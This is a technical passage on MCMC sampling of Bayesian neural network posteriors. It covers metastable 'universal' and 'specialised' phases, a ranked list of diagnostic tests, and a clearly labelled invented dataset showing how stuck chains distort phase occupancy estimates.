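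| Tested at n/d² | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Measure | Excess error | Overlap |
| Universal phase | 0.0122 | 0.883 |
| Specialised phase | 0.0000112 | 0.941 |

For inputs of dimension d = 200, the HMC transition would be at 10,400 observations and the test at 40,000. Even this far past the transition, HMC chains from random starts slowed down near the universal overlap before climbing towards the specialised one, ending about 1% from its predicted value. Barbier and colleagues measured how long the chains took to pass thresholds between the two overlaps for several values of d. An exponential in d fitted these times better than a power law, with chi-squared values of 1.1 to 2.2 against 6.4 to 8.0. For normally distributed output weights, the comparison was inconclusive. Because the number of observations n grows like d², a time exponential in d is exponential in √n.

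HMC can miss a transition when it is started only from random weights. For ReLU with equal output weights, d = 150 and noise variance 0.1, HMC from the true weights followed the specialised branch, while HMC from random weights stayed on the universal one.

Starting from the true weights can also mislead. Barbier and colleagues report that HMC started near them follows the specialised branch even at sample sizes where the universal phase dominates, so the transition can appear at too small a sample size. However, in one of the first paper's ReLU runs, at n/d² = 1 and d = 200, the chain lost its alignment with the true weights and settled in the universal phase. This is much stronger evidence of which phase dominates than a chain that stays where it started.

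Whether the two starts agree can also depend on the size of the model. With tanh and equal output weights, chains from both starts reached the specialised branch at d = 150. In the later paper, chains from random starts in the same kind of model stayed at the universal error longer as d increased.

The later paper also shows that samples from a metastable phase can pass a consistency test that follows from Bayes' rule. When the prior and noise level are correct, the true weights behave like one more independent draw from the posterior. If a prediction has posterior variance v, its mean squared difference from the true output is therefore 2v for a single draw, v for the posterior average, and v(s + 1)/s for the average of s draws. A sampler that violates this relation is wrong, but HMC samples from the universal plateau satisfied it at n/d² = 4, far from the specialised phase.

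### A plateau in deep networks

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar problem on real images. They trained ReLU networks to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10 and sampled the posterior at a low temperature, 0.01. They set the number of examples to 2.5 times the width of each layer and used depth, instead of sample size, as the control parameter.

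Up to five hidden layers, the training and test losses changed smoothly with depth. From six layers on, both dropped abruptly. In these deeper networks, the chains first settled on a plateau where the losses fluctuated around steady values, then fell to a second, lower steady level. In a network with eight layers of width 200 and 500 examples, the plateau lasted a few hundred NUTS iterations. With other samplers, plateaus lasted up to millions of updates. Each NUTS path takes roughly a thousand small steps, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in these counts.

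Averages over the plateau continued the trend from the shallower networks and agreed with an approximate theory that predicts no transition. After the drop, the averages were lower for both losses and disagreed with the theory. An analyst who stopped sampling on the plateau would therefore have seen steady traces and a smooth curve, both consistent with the theory. For a seven-layer network, predictions for individual test images stayed similar after the drop, so comparing predictions alone might not have revealed the second phase.

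Like the ESS, the usual blocking estimate of error can't detect a phase that the chain has yet to enter. Baglioni and colleagues used this method, which averages consecutive draws in blocks and computes a standard error from the block averages. The standard error rises with block size and levels off once the blocks are nearly independent. In the seven-layer network, it levelled off both on the plateau and after the drop, so the estimate from the plateau showed no sign of the later drop. The method did expose a slow run in another experiment, where the standard error never levelled off and R̂ was about 1.4.

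To check that the drop was not caused by one algorithm, they used four samplers:

- Langevin updates without an accept-reject step.
- The same updates with an accept-reject step.
- NUTS.
- The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson method, which shrinks the current parameters slightly, adds fresh prior noise and accepts or rejects the result without using gradients.

All four samplers agreed on the averages, both on the plateau and after the drop. Because the last three have no step-size bias in the long run, this agreement makes a step-size error an unlikely explanation for the drop. The drop also became sharper when the width and the number of examples grew together.

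It is still uncertain which phase has more mass. Baglioni and colleagues saw chains fall from the plateau but never return to it. Suppose a chain leaves after one million steps, then stays in the second phase for nine million. By the usual rule for zero events, the return rate is probably below three per nine million steps. If the escape rate is one per million steps, the odds favour the second phase by at least three to one. But that escape rate rests on a single event, so one such chain is weak evidence. Many chains with the same outcome would be much stronger evidence, as would separate free energies for the two phases. Baglioni and colleagues know of no established mechanism for the drop.

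### The tests in order

The first tests below are the ones that can reveal an unreliable occupancy curve with the least work. Repeating an analysis on fresh datasets is of little use while the chains are stuck, because every repetition would contain the same error.

1. **Start chains in every known phase.** If all of them give the same occupancies, frozen starting points do not explain the curve.
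2. **Sweep n upwards and then downwards**, starting each run from the last state of the previous one. A gap between the two curves is called hysteresis and indicates late switching. Fiore and da Luz describe the same effect when a simulation passes back and forth across a first-order transition.
3. **Count crossings per chain**, from the interior of one phase to the interior of the other. This rules out an estimate that rests on one or two lucky moves.
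4. **Double the run length, including burn-in.** Stable results rule out a plateau that ends within the longer run.
5. **Use a second kind of sampler**, and repeat the original one with smaller steps and larger minibatches. This tests for step-size bias and a wrong effective temperature, but both samplers may be stuck in the same phase.
6. **Compare the occupancies with separately computed free energies.** Agreement rules out most errors that come from slow movement between phases, provided the free-energy chains explore each phase fully and their path between temperatures doesn't leak.
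7. **Repeat the analysis on fresh datasets.** This separates a property of the data source from an accident of one sample.
8. **Change the prior and the phase boundaries.** A real transition should move with the prior by the amount the free energy formula predicts, and should hardly move with a reasonable boundary.

Free-energy calculations can be checked in the same way as the sweeps. For their thermodynamic integration, Baglioni and colleagues ran each series of distributions forward and then back, and required the two estimates to agree within their statistical errors.

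### An invented dataset

Suppose a model has a simple phase A and a complex, more accurate phase B, and that for one dataset the free-energy difference is

ΔF = 1.5 + 2 log n − 0.01n.

The two phases have equal mass at n = 1,629. The mean time to leave A is exp(0.006n) steps, and the mean time to leave B follows from the balance of flows between the phases. The analyst, who knows none of this, runs each chain for 20,000 steps from random starts, all of which fall into A.

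The table shows the estimated occupancy of B, averaged over many chains. Each sweep changes the sample size by 200 observations at a time and runs 20,000 sampling steps at each size. The upward sweep begins in A and the downward sweep in B.

| n | Starts in A | Starts in B | Upward sweep | Downward sweep | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,400 | 12% | 14% | 12% | 13% | 12% |
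| 1,600 | 30% | 61% | 34% | 59% | 44% |
| 1,800 | 17% | 96% | 51% | 96% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 99.8% | 60% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 2,400 | 0.6% | over 99.9% | 64% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

In chains started at random, B becomes more common up to n = 1,600 and then almost disappears. From these chains alone, the analyst would conclude that B never dominates. Chains started in B, which the analyst knows from a trained network, match this curve up to n = 1,400 but differ from it at larger sizes.

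The sweeps show hysteresis from n = 1,600. The upward sweep reaches 50% near n = 1,800, about 170 observations too late. It then levels off near 64% because the chains remaining in A can no longer leave it. The gap between the sweeps never closes at larger n.

Chains started in A cross an average of 29 times at n = 1,200, 8 times at 1,400, 1.5 times at 1,600 and 0.1 times at 2,000. Twenty chains at n = 1,400 give about 156 crossings, enough to measure ΔF with a standard error of 0.16 nats. The analyst can trust the count at n = 1,400, which gives a ΔF of about 2.0, but not the counts at 1,600 or above.

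Doubling the run length leaves the results at n = 1,200 and n = 1,400 unchanged. At n = 2,000, the occupancy estimated from chains started in A rises from 6% to 11%. When an occupancy nearly doubles with the run length, most of the chains have not yet left their starting phase.

Suppose a second sampler gives the same occupancies as the first at n = 1,200 and 1,400, but at n = 2,000 both samplers stay in whichever phase they start in. The agreement at the two smaller sizes makes step-size bias unlikely there. Any agreement at n = 2,000 is uninformative.

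With 2,000 observations, the chains at β = 0.7 switch phases about as often as they do with 1,400, and counting the draws in each phase again gives a ΔF of 2.0. Within the phases, B's average total loss is 17.1 nats lower than A's at β = 0.7 and 18.0 nats lower at β = 1. Integrating this difference from β = 0.7 to β = 1 lowers ΔF by 5.3 nats to −3.3, so the odds at β = 1 are 27 to one in favour of B. Linear interpolation between the β = 1 values of ΔF at n = 1,400 and n = 2,000 gives a zero crossing near n = 1,626, with a standard error of about 13 observations.

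This precision applies to one dataset. If the log-likelihood gap of each observation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the crossing varies between datasets by about 460 observations. Ten fresh datasets would therefore locate the average crossing only to within about 145 observations. If B overtakes A in all ten, the analyst can be fairly confident that the transition is typical, but should report its location as a range.

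Suppose half the squared parameter length is larger in B than in A, giving B a prior penalty of 2 nats. Doubling the standard deviation of the normal prior reduces this penalty to 0.5 nats, so the crossing should fall from 1,629 to 1,457 observations. If repeating the free-energy calculation gives this shift, the result supports the explanation in terms of posterior mass. Moving the phase boundary enough to relabel 2% of the samples near the crossing shifts the crossing by only about 9 observations.

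The transition from A to B is real and occurs near 1,630 observations in this dataset. The original curve did not show it because the chains got stuck in A just as B became dominant.

### When a phase may be missing

All these tests start from a list of known phases. If there is an undiscovered phase C, chains started in A and B can agree with each other, cross often and match the free energies estimated separately for each phase, while missing most of the posterior. Tempering may not help, since it can fail to find a narrow phase at every temperature.

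This problem does not affect the odds of B against A. In the invented dataset, B would still become more probable than A near 1,630 observations even if C held 99% of the posterior, but B would not dominate the posterior.

An independent estimate of the total free energy can reveal posterior mass that the sampler missed. If the estimate is 0.5 nats lower than the free energy computed from all the known phases combined, 39% of the posterior mass lies outside those phases. This check works only if the method used to estimate the total finds the missing phase.

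Simulated data can be used to estimate the average occupancy of each phase without a Markov chain. If the analyst draws a parameter from the prior and generates a dataset from it, that parameter is an exact draw from the resulting posterior. The analyst can therefore repeat this many times and count how often the true parameter falls in each phase, provided the definition of the phases does not refer to the true parameter. With 100 datasets, a phase with an average occupancy of 3% would appear at least once with 95% probability. This test can suggest phases to add to the list, but a real dataset may come from a source atypical of the prior.

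Barbier and colleagues started chains at the true weights, which isn't possible with real data. The closest substitute is to start chains at the weights of networks trained on much more data, then check whether the chains stay there at smaller sample sizes. However, training may miss the same phase that the sampler misses.

### Which phase matters for trained networks

If no practical algorithm can leave a metastable phase, the phase that dominates the posterior may seem irrelevant to the networks people train. Experiments on specialisation give this argument some support. With ReLU and equal output weights, Barbier and colleagues found that Adam stalled at twice the universal error, the same error as a single HMC draw from the metastable phase. The time Adam needed to improve on this grew exponentially with d.

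Making the student wider reduced the error, but the student still did not reach the specialised phase. When the teacher had 100 hidden units and the student 500, Adam reached about 1.2 times the universal error, which is the error expected from averaging five draws in the metastable phase. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the wide student in effect combines several such draws. The metastable phase predicted the error of a network trained with a realistic budget better than the specialised phase did.

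The correspondence is not exact. With tanh, Adam stopped near the universal error, about half that of a single HMC draw, so knowing the metastable phase was not enough to predict the trained network's error. The networks were also learning from random teachers, and the exponential times describe how the escape time grows with d, so a network of moderate size may escape. In the deep networks that Baglioni and colleagues sampled, the plateau ended within a feasible run, so a result that described only the plateau would have depended on when they stopped sampling.

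An analyst interested in trained networks can reasonably study the metastable phase by sampling within it and estimating its loss and local learning coefficient. The analyst should report the starting distribution, algorithm and run length, because the results describe training under those conditions and not the posterior odds.
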